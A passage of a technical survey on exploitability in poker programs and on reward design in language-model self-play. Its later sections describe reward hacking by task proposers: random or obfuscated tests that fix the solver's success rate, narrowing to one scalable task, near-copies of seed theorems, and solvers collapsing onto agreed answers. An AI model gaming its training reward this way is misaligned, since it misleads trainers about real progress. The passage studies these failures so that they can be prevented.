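| 10 buckets | 277 | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 buckets with forgetting | 241 | 289 | 61 |
| Hyperborean 2011, about 100 times larger | not given | 104 | 41 |

Most of the exploitability remaining after CFR was therefore avoidable, even with the same buckets. Stopping CFR when its exploitability was lowest would have achieved only about an eighth of CFR-BR's improvement with ten buckets and about a fifth with 9,000, so the choice of training opponent mattered much more than the late overfitting. Even a two-bucket strategy small enough to fit on a floppy disk was exploitable for only 218, which is lower than the figures for five of the seven competition programs in the earlier table.

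The figure of 41 was the lowest anyone had reported for the game. In January 2015, Bowling, Johanson and two other researchers announced in *Science* that they had essentially solved the game after a three-month computation.

### The cost in ordinary matches

The CFR-BR strategies were less exploitable than the CFR strategies but won less, so lower exploitability did not mean better play in these matches. With ten buckets, they lost to the CFR strategy that used the same buckets by 24 to 26 milliblinds a hand, and with 9,000 buckets they lost by 17 to 19.

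This comparison favours CFR, because an equilibrium of the smaller game cannot lose on average to any strategy that uses the same buckets. A fairer test was against Hyperborean 2011, whose abstraction is about 100 times larger. All four strategies lost to it, by 7.5 to 40 milliblinds a hand, but in each abstraction the CFR strategy lost less than the CFR-BR one.

Switching from CFR to CFR-BR lowered true exploitability by more than 200 milliblinds a hand but worsened match results, so CFR-BR is the worse choice for a trainer who cares about results against programs like these. The loss of 25 milliblinds is much smaller than the improvement in the worst case, but it is half of what a strong professional hopes to win. The opposing programs were all made with CFR, so the matches do not show how CFR-BR would do against people or other kinds of program.

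Rudolph and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their five smaller games, where the less exploitable algorithms also won more matches. The two findings are compatible because some of the algorithms in the smaller games had barely learned to play, and a general improvement in play helps against both a best-responding opponent and a typical one. CFR and CFR-BR both produce competent strategies using the same limited set of buckets, so the program has to give up some winnings against ordinary opponents to protect itself against the best response.

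### Measuring how hard a program is to exploit

Davis (2015), in *Using Response Functions for Strategy Training and Evaluation*, argues that exploitability is too pessimistic because it ignores how hard the worst case is to bring about. A player who always raises is exploitable for 3,698 milliblinds a hand, almost five times as much as one who always folds. But the player who always folds gets its worst result against almost any opponent, while the one who always raises gets it only against exactly the right counter-strategy.

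He also cites a study by Waugh of strategies for Leduc poker. Exploitability had a correlation of only 0.15 with tournament ranking when the ranking used total winnings, and 0.30 when the weakest player dropped out after each round. The most that a strategy can lose to any *equilibrium* opponent correlated much more strongly with ranking, at 0.84 and 0.87. An equilibrium opponent wins from outright mistakes but doesn't adapt to a particular strategy's habits. However, calculating this maximum loss is at least as hard as solving the game.

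Davis therefore proposes a range of exploiters between the two extremes of a fixed opponent and a perfect best response. Let $f(\sigma)$ be an exploiter's reply to strategy $\sigma$, and $u_f$ its payoff. He calls $f$ a "pretty-good response" if

$$u_f(\sigma, f(\sigma)) \geq u_f(\sigma, f(\sigma')) \quad \text{for all } \sigma, \sigma'$$

In words, the exploiter never does better by preparing for the wrong opponent. Davis proves that such an exploiter behaves as though it always picked the best reply from some fixed set of strategies. If that set is $D$, the exploiter's winnings differ from the measured weakness $M_D$ only by the value of the game. When $D$ contains one strategy, $M_D$ is the result of a match against that strategy, and when $D$ contains every strategy, $M_D$ is exploitability.

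Davis used this idea to compare a CFR strategy with a CFR-BR strategy. The exploiters were best responses that could use only a limited number of card buckets. He sorted cards into these buckets by a different method from the one used in training, so as not to favour CFR. CFR-BR did much better than CFR against an exploiter with no limit, but it lost more than CFR to the limited exploiters, even when they had about twice as many decision points as the two strategies. Only a very sophisticated opponent could get close to CFR's worst-case loss. Davis suggests that CFR-BR learns to be too cautious because its training opponent has access to its strategy and to card distinctions that CFR-BR lacks.

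### Training on the limited measure

A trainer can also target one of these limited measures directly. In the method Davis calls CFR-$f$, the program learns by CFR while the opponent replies with $f$ in every round. If $f$ is a pretty-good response and the program's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, its average strategy scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result against $f$. The theorem therefore guarantees that the method optimises the measure, but it does not cover opponents outside $D$.

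In 2014, Davis and two colleagues published experiments in Leduc poker, using tree-search exploiters, that showed how large the gap could be. Davis's thesis repeats the test in a version of Texas hold'em with five buckets at each stage and 3.6 million decision points. In this game, tree search still lost 41 milliblinds a hand after 50 million samples, against a CFR strategy that was exploitable for 282. Davis replaced it with a "frequentist best response", which plays a set number of hands against the program, calling or raising at random, and records how the program acts. It then computes a best response to the recorded behavior, assuming that the program calls in any situation it has not seen. This exploiter needed fewer than 100,000 hands, and less than a minute, to beat the same CFR strategy.

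Davis trained a program against an exploiter that saw 10,000 hands. An ordinary CFR strategy beat this exploiter by 75 milliblinds a hand after 20 minutes of training, while the new program was still losing to it after 24 hours. With more training, the new program did better than CFR against this exploiter. It also did better against exploiters that saw only 1,000 or 3,000 hands.

The program's exploitability levelled off at over 1,000 milliblinds a hand, even against only opponents who used the same five buckets. Folding every hand would have been less exploitable, and the CFR strategy was exploitable for just 4 milliblinds a hand by the same measure. The program's score against its training exploiter kept improving after its exploitability had stopped falling and begun to rise slightly.

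Training against stronger exploiters worked less well. The program trained against a 30,000-hand exploiter only equalled CFR on its own measure, and the one trained against a 100,000-hand exploiter did worse than CFR, even after 5.8 million rounds. Both remained quite exploitable by an exploiter that saw a million hands. The second program was still improving when training ended, so it might have caught up eventually. The theorem does not guarantee this, because these exploiters depend on random samples and do not strictly meet the condition for a pretty-good response.

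If an opponent can learn about the program trained against 10,000 hands only by playing it, collecting enough hands to exploit it might take a long time. An opponent with a copy of the program can easily generate a million hands.

### What equilibrium play leaves unearned

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) measured how much an equilibrium strategy fails to win from weak players in Leduc poker. They wrote simple opponents with obvious faults, such as one that raises 95% of the time and one that folds 95% of the time. AlphaExploitem trained against eight of these, along with past versions of itself and a league of stronger ones. They held out another twelve, with different mixtures of similar faults, for testing.

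AlphaExploitem's network takes as input a record of all earlier hands against the same opponent, so it can adapt to how that opponent plays. The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand. The last row averages what a perfect best response to each opponent would win.

| Player | Eight training opponents | Twelve held-out opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem without its record of earlier hands | 0.54 | 0.52 |
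| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Best response | 1.53 | 1.92 |

The equilibrium strategy earned just over a quarter of the available winnings. AlphaExploitem earned 72% against the opponents it had trained on and 60% against the held-out opponents. Without the record, it did no better than equilibrium play against the held-out opponents, so its advantage there came from adapting. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with three cards, the equilibrium strategy only broke even against two of the seven training opponents, although a best response would have won 0.25 a hand from each.

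These opponents are much worse than anything in a poker competition, and in the Leduc tests none of them changed its strategy during play. The figures therefore show how much equilibrium play can fail to win in an extreme case, but they do not show that AlphaExploitem is safe from exploitation. Murgoci and colleagues report that it came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy, but such an opponent does not try to exploit it. A different opponent could play badly for a while to draw it into a lopsided strategy, then switch to the best response to that strategy.

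### Is a field of opponents a stable goal?

Game theorists object that a program's average in these matches depends on who is in the field, and the field will change, not least because other people will study the program. Its exploitability stays the same whoever enters and however the organisers keep score. Davis himself points out that poker strategies can beat each other in a cycle, and he asks whether it is better to beat one opponent heavily and lose narrowly to many, or to win a little from everyone. The 2010 competition supports the point, since Rockhopper won when the weakest entrants were eliminated one by one and PULPO won when total winnings counted.

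That is a good reason not to tune a program to one tournament, but a weaker reason to treat exploitability as the goal. Minimising exploitability also assumes a particular opponent, one who knows the program's entire strategy and can compute a perfect response to it. In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone without the full strategy in advance could win as much as the best response does. Assuming such an opponent is reasonable for KataGo, which anyone can download, but much less so for a private poker program that plays each opponent for a few thousand hands.

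A trainer can also balance low exploitability against winnings from an expected opponent. In the restricted Nash response method, the training opponent plays a fixed model of the expected opponent with probability $p$ and otherwise learns by CFR. At $p = 0$ the result is an equilibrium strategy, and at $p = 1$ it is a best response to the model. For values in between, no strategy that is equally or less exploitable wins more from the model. The trainer still has to choose the model and $p$, but can see how much exploitability rises with each extra unit of winnings.

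Another approach is to exploit opponents while risking only what they have already given away. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes how Ganzfried and Sandholm did this in 2015, after conjecturing in earlier work that it was impossible. The program starts with an equilibrium strategy. Whenever the opponent makes a mistake that would lose something even against equilibrium play, the program adds this "gift" to a running total. It switches to an exploiting strategy only when that strategy could lose no more than the total, so on average it never ends up below the value of the game. To avoid overestimating a gift, it assumes that the rest of the opponent's strategy was as damaging to the program as the observed action allows.

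A player can safely try to win more than the equilibrium strategy would only if opponents make gifts, which are mistakes that raise the equilibrium strategy's winnings. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts because the equal mixture breaks even against every opponent, so any attempt to win more carries some risk. Poker has plenty, as the equilibrium strategy's winnings in Leduc show.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's method also needs an exact equilibrium, which nobody has for no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini adapt it by starting from an approximate equilibrium and replacing the value of the game with that strategy's worst-case result. The program can then exploit its opponents without lowering that worst-case result. But the guarantee is weak if the starting strategy is highly exploitable. For the no-limit programs that Lisý and Bowling tested, the guaranteed result would be worse than folding every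 hand.

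## What happens when task generators are rewarded for the learner's failures

A poker exploiter has to win under rules it cannot change. In much language-model self-play, however, the proposer writes the solver's tasks and is rewarded, within limits, when the solver fails them. The proposer therefore chooses the test that measures the weakness it is rewarded for finding. Faulty answer keys are one danger, but this arrangement can go wrong even if every task is marked correctly.

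### The difficulty reward

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single language model as both proposer and solver, without any tasks written by people. Each task involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples. When it writes the program, it sees a short description and half of the examples, and the program must also work on the other half, so it cannot just list the answers. Running the programs gives the correct answers, so the proposer does not have to work them out.

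The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. To reward the proposer, the trainer has the solver attempt each task several times and records the solve rate $s$, the share of attempts that succeed. The proposer's reward is then

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

The proposer's reward for a task is the solver's failure rate, except that the reward is zero if the solver fails every attempt. If the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, the reward is 0.875, and if it succeeds seven times, the reward is 0.125. Without the exception, the proposer could get the maximum reward by writing impossible tasks.

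The trained systems did improve. A model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score from 40.2% to 50.4% on nine coding and mathematics benchmarks that were not used in training. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although all the training tasks were about programs. The model therefore improved beyond the tasks it trained on, but these results do not show that the difficulty reward caused the improvement.

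### The most profitable solve rate

In Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, the proposer puts bugs into real software projects. It removes or reverts some code, then deletes or weakens the tests that would have caught the damage. The solver receives the missing tests as a specification and has to repair the code. An invalid bug costs the proposer 1 point. A valid one earns

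$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - 1.8s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

The formula seems to favour bugs that the solver almost never fixes. But the trainer estimates $s$ from only eight attempts, and a bug with a very low solve rate will often defeat all eight and earn the penalty. Suppose the solver's true chance of fixing a bug is $p$. The average of $1 - 1.8s$ is $1 - 1.8p$, and it needs only one correction. When all eight attempts fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^8$, the proposer gets −0.8 instead of 1. (When all eight succeed, the two lines of the formula agree.) The expected reward is therefore

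$$R(p) = 1 - 1.8\,[\,p + (1-p)^8\,]$$

| True solve rate $p$ | Chance that all eight attempts fail | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | −0.28 |
| 0.10 | 43% | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 17% | 0.34 |
| 0.26 | 9% | 0.37 |
| 0.40 | 2% | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | almost 0 | −0.44 |

Wei and colleagues put the best solve rate at around 0.2. Setting the slope of the expected reward to zero gives $1 - 8^{-1/7}$, or about 0.26, but the curve is so flat there that both rates give nearly the same reward. The difficulty reward in *Absolute Zero* peaks at the same point if the solver makes eight attempts, because its expected value is $1 - [\,p + (1-p)^8\,]$. The best solve rate depends on the number of attempts but not on the size of the penalty. With 64 attempts, it falls to about 0.06.

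A proposer that has learned to hit this target will make the solver fail about three quarters of the time, however good the solver becomes. The failure rate on generated tasks is then no better a measure of progress than the 50% win rate of a system playing against itself. If the failure rate falls, the solver may have improved or the proposer may have become worse at judging difficulty.

### Keeping the solver at that rate

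Wei and colleagues worry that the proposer can hold the solver at the best rate without teaching it anything. They derive two ways of doing this from the rules of the game, but do not report seeing a trained proposer use either.

The more direct way is to make success random. If the proposer can write the tests, it can include one that passes with probability $p$ whatever the solver does. The trainer might respond by requiring tests to give the same result every time they run on the same code. The proposer could then write a test that computes a number from the text of the solver's code and passes or fails based on that number. The result is fixed for a given piece of code but still effectively random across the solver's attempts. If the original code must also pass, the proposer can write the test to always pass that exact code.

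Fixing the tests does not close the loophole, because the proposer can put the random failure into the program itself and then scramble the whole codebase so thoroughly that the solver cannot find it. The solver's best response is then to do nothing and pass by chance some of the time. The researchers think this is hard to rule out in theory as long as the proposer can write arbitrary programs.

Something similar could happen with the output-prediction tasks in *Absolute Zero*. Suppose a program runs its input through a calculation far too long for the solver to follow, then returns the remainder after division by four. The program is valid and deterministic, and running it gives the correct answer. A solver that guesses will succeed a quarter of the time, which is almost exactly the success rate at which the task generator's reward is highest.

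The other strategy, which the researchers call the tunnel-vision challenger, requires much less freedom. The proposer finds one kind of task with adjustable difficulty and proposes nothing else. With long multiplication, for example, it can add digits whenever the solver improves. It can also chain several moderately hard problems and require the solver to get them all right. If the solver gets each problem right 80% of the time, it solves a chain of six 26% of the time. If training raises its accuracy on each problem to 90%, the proposer can lengthen the chain to 13 and bring the solve rate back down to 25%.

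In this case the tasks are sound and the solver learns something, at least for a while. It gets better at multiplication, or at avoiding slips in long chains, but doesn't practise the other skills the trainer wanted. The proposer's reward stays at its maximum while the benefit to general play shrinks towards zero. The reward therefore overstates the gain, and checking individual tasks would not reveal this because each one is sound.

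In poker, a program becomes safer as training approaches the game's optimum, but here the trainer does not want to reach the optimum. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend limiting self-play, basing the proposer's tasks on large and varied real material, such as existing code, and keeping the proposer close to its initial instructions. They also doubt that even a very capable proposer would invent the random-test strategy without some awareness of its own situation.

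### How much the difficulty reward contributes

The system trained in this way started from a model with 32 billion parameters and gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems. The researchers put the usual standard error of such comparisons on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points, well below the gain. The self-play system also stayed ahead of a comparison model trained on the same projects with issue descriptions and tests from human sources. Problems in both benchmarks come with descriptions in ordinary English, which the self-play system never saw in training, so it had not merely practised the test format.

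These results leave open whether a clever proposer would exploit the difficulty reward, because that reward had hardly any effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with a reward that depended only on whether the bug was valid, the solver did almost as well. They suspect that a solve rate from eight attempts is too noisy, and a single number too uninformative, for the proposer to learn which features make a bug hard. If so, the proposer was unlikely to learn to exploit the reward either.

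Generating fresh tasks mattered more than carefully setting the reward for them. A solver trained only on bugs from earlier self-play runs did worse than one whose proposer kept producing new ones. When simply asked to introduce a bug, the proposer tended to change a single line, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned less. Telling the proposer to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and having it also revert past changes to the project worked best. So in practice the proposer narrowed its tasks towards trivial ones, which is not what the tunnel-vision argument predicts.

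Most of the improvement in *Absolute Zero* also came without any reward for difficulty. The full method raised the model's average score from 39.8% to 46.8%. A version that trained only the solver scored 45.4%, achieving about four fifths of that gain, although the model received no reward for the tasks it wrote. Changing the prompt for generating tasks had a larger effect. When Zhao and colleagues no longer showed the model past tasks or asked it for something different, the score dropped to 43.8%.

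*CompassPlay* (2026) repeats the comparison with a similar 7-billion-parameter model and adds a different proposer reward, gradient alignment. The scores are averages over the last quarter of training.

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| None (only the solver is trained) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4% | 50.4% |

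The training tasks were all about code. The difficulty reward scored 1.9 points higher than the untrained proposer on coding but 0.3 points lower on mathematics. The mathematics gap is too small to show a reversal, since the figures for the two rewards are averages of three runs, the untrained figure comes from a single run, and the three difficulty runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points in mathematics. The results also varied by benchmark. The untrained proposer led by 66.1% to 60.7% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but trailed by 37.7% to 43.9% on AMC23, which has only 40 problems.

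The table suggests that the difficulty reward modestly improved results on tasks like those the proposer was writing, with no sign that the improvement carried over to other kinds of tasks. The "untrained" proposer shared its weights with the solver, so its tasks still changed as the solver learned.

### Rewarding tasks for what they teach

Two tasks with the same solve rate can differ greatly in value. A task decided by chance and a well-chosen exercise might both have a solve rate of 26%. Gradient alignment is meant to distinguish them by estimating whether training on a task would help with the problems the trainer cares about.

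Let $L_{\text{ref}}(\theta)$ be the solver's error on a set of reference problems, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. Let $g$ be the gradient of its error on a proposed task with a verified solution, meaning the direction in which that error rises fastest. A small training step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters to $\theta - \eta g$, and the error on the reference problems falls by

$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx \eta\, \langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$$

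where $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient for the reference problems. If the two gradients point in similar directions, practising the task should also help with the reference problems. If they are at right angles, it should make no difference.

The inner product $\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$ also grows with the length of $g$, so the proposer could raise it by writing tasks whose gradients are larger but no better aligned with $g_{\text{ref}}$. The method therefore uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which ignores their length. With one run of each, the inner-product version did better on mathematics for much of training, then peaked and declined, while the cosine version was still improving at the end. The decline looks like overoptimisation, though one run is weak evidence.

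For the coding experiments, the reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. Gradient alignment beat the difficulty reward on average on all eight benchmarks, by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The mathematics figure calls for some caution because gradient alignment steered the proposer towards code tasks that help with mathematics, while the difficulty reward had no such guidance. The reference problems also came from the training half of the collection that MATH500 tests.

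Computing the gradients also takes time. After 40 GPU-hours, the difficulty reward was 1.8 points ahead of gradient alignment on coding. After 69 GPU-hours, gradient alignment was ahead by about 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. The rest of its lead came from training for longer.

In theorem proving, the new reward had its own loophole. The solver wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the goal was to prove 3,323 target theorems. The researchers gave the proposer a seed, which was a theorem the solver had already proved, and asked for a related theorem. There was no outside reference set, so $g_{\text{ref}}$ came from the solver's proof of the seed.

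The proposer could see the theorem that defined its target, and the easiest way to match a theorem's gradient is to copy the theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies of their seeds. With the difficulty reward, the figure had fallen below 1% by the 40th round. An audit at round 39 found that 77.5% of the aligned proposals matched their seeds exactly, ignoring differences in names and spacing.

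The remedy was to multiply the cosine by $1 - J$, where $J$ is the overlap in wording between the proposal and its seed, from 0 to 1. A near-copy with a cosine of 1 and an overlap of 0.9 scores 0.1, less than the 0.18 for a theorem with a cosine of 0.3 and an overlap of 0.4. Copying was below 0.5% from round 60 onwards. With this reward, the solver proved as many targets in 93 rounds as it had in 150 with the difficulty reward, using 40% less computation. By round 150 the totals were close, at 2,031 with the new reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward.

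*CompassPlay* also reports how each ingredient performed without the other, measured by the average number of extra targets proved in rounds 15 to 115, relative to the difficulty reward.

| Proposer's reward | Near-copies at round 115 | Extra targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment alone | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty alone | 0% | −7.9 |
| Alignment and novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

The proposer's copying was plainly reward hacking, yet the solver trained on the copies did slightly better than the one trained with the difficulty reward. Perhaps the copies did little harm because the solver was also attempting the unsolved targets in every round. Novelty alone eliminated copying but gave the worst results of the three. The ranking is uncertain, because the difference was only three targets out of 3,323 and each method had only one run. Still, a trainer who judged these rewards by the proposer's behaviour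 would have ranked alignment alone last, even though it did not lead to the fewest theorems proved.

The most literal approach, used by a method called SOAR, is to train a copy of the solver on the proposed tasks and reward the proposer if the copy improves. *CompassPlay* reports a single run of its own version of SOAR, in which 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours and the model finished below its starting scores in both coding and mathematics. This version had to depart from the original recipe in five ways, so the result is better evidence of how much compute the approach takes and how difficult it is than of how well it works.

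### Regret in generated environments

Researchers met the same problem earlier in unsupervised environment design, where a generator creates levels, such as mazes, and an agent learns to complete them. If the generator is rewarded for making the agent fail, it tends to produce levels that are impossible to complete.

PAIRED, a method from 2020, rewards the generator for regret instead. In this field, regret is the difference between the best possible result on a level and the result the agent gets:

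$$\text{regret}(\pi, \theta) = U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi)$$

where $\theta$ is now the level, $\pi$ the agent's policy and $\pi^*_\theta$ the best policy for that level. An impossible level has no regret, because the best policy fails too. If the generator and the agent reach an equilibrium, the agent's largest regret on any level is as small as possible. That resembles the guarantee of low exploitability, with each level judged against what an ideal player could do there.

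Computing regret requires the best policy for every level, so in practice trainers estimate regret instead. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two common estimates in a simulated robot-navigation task. They compared the estimates with the agent's results on 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never completed to those it always did. One estimate was slightly correlated with the success rate but not with how much the agent could still learn from a level. The other was weakly correlated with how much the agent could still learn, but was so noisy that it also prioritized levels the agent had already mastered.

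This can happen because the first estimate takes the best result the agent has ever had on a level and subtracts the result its own network predicts, averaged over the steps of the attempt. Suppose an agent always completes a level, for a score of 1, but can see so little of its surroundings that it predicts 0.6. The estimate is 0.4, although the true regret is zero. If the agent has never completed a level, its best result there is 0, so the estimate cannot be positive unless the prediction is negative. Yet if the level is possible, the true regret is as high as it can be. Rutherford and colleagues also blame poor predictions for the failure.

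For levels known to be possible, true regret is close to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. Choosing among those levels by this score gave some of the best results in the study, but the score did badly when the researchers applied it to all levels, including impossible ones. *Absolute Zero* also uses a difficulty reward of $1 - s$, where $s$ is the solver's success rate, but gives no reward for unsolved tasks. This rule excludes impossible tasks, along with possible ones that are still too hard for the solver.

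Their own method selects levels with a high value of $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the agent succeeds half the time. Averaged over all possible levels in the single-robot task, it did about as well as the alternatives, but when each method was tested on its own worst levels, it did better than all of them except true regret.

A level decided by a coin toss would also earn the highest possible score under this rule. The method avoids the problem because its levels are deterministic and come from a random generator that isn't rewarded for the score. If a trainer rewarded a proposer for $p(1-p)$, the strategies that Wei and colleagues describe would still work, with a target of one half instead of one quarter.

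### Partners who sabotage the game

Regret deals with impossible levels, but it can fail when the generated "level" is another player. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, study adversaries in cooperative games, where both players share the reward. An adversary trained to lower its partner's score can do so by not cooperating, without finding any weakness in the partner.

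In one simple game, the learner chooses A or B and its partner chooses C, D or E. Both get 1 point for A with C or B with D, 0 for A with D or B with C, and −1 whenever the partner plays E. If the partner is an adversary rewarded for the learner's losses, it will always play E. The learner then gets −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage because the adversary also lowers its own score in the game.

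PAIRED's comparison with another agent does not help here, because a partner can cooperate with one agent and sabotage the other, creating a large performance gap unrelated to skill. A maze cannot do this because it is the same for every agent.

The researchers allow only rational adversaries, meaning those whose policy is a best response to at least one policy that a partner might have. In the example, E is never a best response, but C is the best response to A, and D is the best response to B. An adversary facing a learner who always plays A will now choose D. This is a useful test because the learner can improve by playing B more often. The learner's safest strategy is to play A and B equally often, which earns at least 0.5 on average against any rational partner. The condition has no effect in a two-player zero-sum game, because an exploiter that hurts its opponent as much as possible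 is already playing a best response.

To impose the condition in training, the method adds a third agent, called a manipulator. The adversary trains only to score well with the manipulator as its partner, so it always has an incentive to play properly. The manipulator calculates how its behaviour changes the adversary's next training step, and plays so that what the adversary learns will lower the learner's performance.

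One test was a grid game in which two players score by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's positions. The table gives the average reward of agents trained in different ways, both during training and against two new rational adversaries. One adversary minimises the agent's score, and the other looks for partners with whom a different agent would have done much better.

| Training method | In training | Against a score-minimising adversary | Against a regret-seeking adversary |
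|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same with rational adversaries | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED with rational adversaries | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Ordinary adversarial training failed completely, because the adversary collected no coins and the learner never earned anything. With rational adversaries, PAIRED did slightly worse than self-play in training but lost far less to the regret-seeking adversary. The new adversaries are only partly held out, because they use the same kind of manipulator as the training method, and the regret-seeking one has much the same objective as PAIRED.

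The method can also expose weaknesses in finished agents. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, a pair trained by self-play scored 240. A rational adversary reduced the score to 4.6 by walking counterclockwise around its partner when the partner expected it to go clockwise. A human newcomer might easily do the same, so the weakness is worth fixing. An unrestricted adversary would have blocked its partner's way, which would defeat any cook and so would not reveal a weakness particular to this agent.

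Rationality is a loose condition because it requires only that the adversary's behaviour make sense with some conceivable partner. In a complicated game, there may be a partner that justifies almost any behaviour. The condition also does not prepare an agent for real saboteurs. In the coin game, every agent in the table scored zero against an adversary that was free to ruin the game for both players.

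## Whether independent checks prevent the failure

Random tests, copied theorems and sabotage all distort the measurement of weakness, so the problem may be the measurement rather than the decision to train on weaknesses. If the tasks and answers were checked by something that neither the proposer nor the solver could influence, a proposer could earn reward only from real failures. Researchers have tried to do this by filtering the tasks that enter training, grading answers with language models, and verifying proofs with software.

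### Filtering the tasks

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separates two decisions that trainers often treat as one. A filter determines which of the proposer's tasks enter the training pool, and a reward determines what the model learns from those tasks. A good reward might seem to make the filter unnecessary, since a bad task should earn little reward and so have little influence.

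A single model with 4 billion parameters was trained as both proposer and solver, on Python output-prediction tasks like those in *Absolute Zero*. The filter runs each program twice and admits it to the pool only if it finishes and gives the same output both times. Without the filter, every proposal the software can parse enters the pool.

The trainer rewards the solver for either correctness or agreement. When it rewards correctness, an answer scores 1 if it matches the Python interpreter's output. When it rewards agreement, the solver answers each problem 16 times, and each answer scores the fraction of the 16 that match it. If 12 answers are identical, each scores 0.75, even if they are wrong. The proposer's reward is the solver's failure rate, measured against either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer claimed.

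The table gives the solver's accuracy on separate test problems after training, in Python and in a small artificial language used as a control. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

| Answer key for the proposer's reward | Solver rewarded for | Python, filter | Python, no filter | Small language, filter | Small language, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
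| Interpreter | Truth | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Proposer's claim | Truth | not run | 0.006 | not run | 0.58 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

In Python, under every reward tested with the filter, solvers learned with it and collapsed completely without it. Solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer only with the other answers to the same task, and the easiest way to earn more is to make those answers more alike. Once all 16 agree, there is nothing left to compare, so the solver keeps whatever answer it has settled on. Within about 200 steps, the agreement reward exceeded true accuracy by nearly 1, the largest gap possible. The reward did nothing to limit the influence of bad tasks, because the order reversed and ambiguous tasks ended up earning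 more of it than clean ones.

Solvers rewarded for correct answers failed for a different reason. Without the filter, the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output depended on random ordering, how the computer displays decimals, or side effects. An answer that matched one run of such a program could be wrong on the next, so the solver learned nothing even when its answers were checked against the interpreter's actual output.

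The small language removes this second problem. It has 15 operators and two whole-number variables, and every valid expression has exactly one value. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for truth stayed near their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for agreement still got much worse. The collapse into agreement is therefore a result of the training method, whereas the other collapse needed an environment in which a program can have several outputs. (Each score in the small language comes from 150 expressions, so differences of a few points mean little.)

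Pu and colleagues also report what they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. When they rewarded the solver for agreement and left the filter off, the Python solver collapsed faster if the proposer was scored against the interpreter's output than if it was scored against its own claims. Their explanation is that a proposer with access to the truth writes clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's answers converge quickly. The solver's reward does not depend on whether those answers are correct. With the filter on, training with the same two rewards reached 0.67.

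The evidence for this paradox is limited to the speed of one pair of Python runs, both of which ended near zero. In the small language, the solver with the better-informed proposer finished ahead, at 0.38 against 0.18. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the claim that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks.

Their broader conclusion, that no reward is enough without the filter, also needs some qualification. They define the proposer's reward as the failure rate, without the rule in *Absolute Zero* that gives no reward for a task the solver always fails. A program with unpredictable output therefore earned close to the maximum. *Absolute Zero*'s rule might have slowed the collapse, though a program that randomly prints one of four values would still earn a high reward under it. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that a bonus for rare answers can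 stop a model rewarded for agreement from collapsing onto its initial majority answer. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group, and a fixed-size bonus worked only if the trainer added it before this division. Such a bonus keeps the answers varied, but it gives the model no information about which is right.

### How much leakage a filter can tolerate

Pu and colleagues tested how strict the filter has to be by letting through a fixed share of the programs it would have rejected. Neither reward used the interpreter's output in these runs.

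With a 5% leak, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test problems barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, then fell to 0.004 with a 40% leak. A broader score, which averaged in easier problems and other kinds of task, was still 0.329 with the 40% leak, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. It fell below that value only with a 70% leak, so a trainer who watched only the broad score would have missed the earlier collapse in the skill the model was practising.

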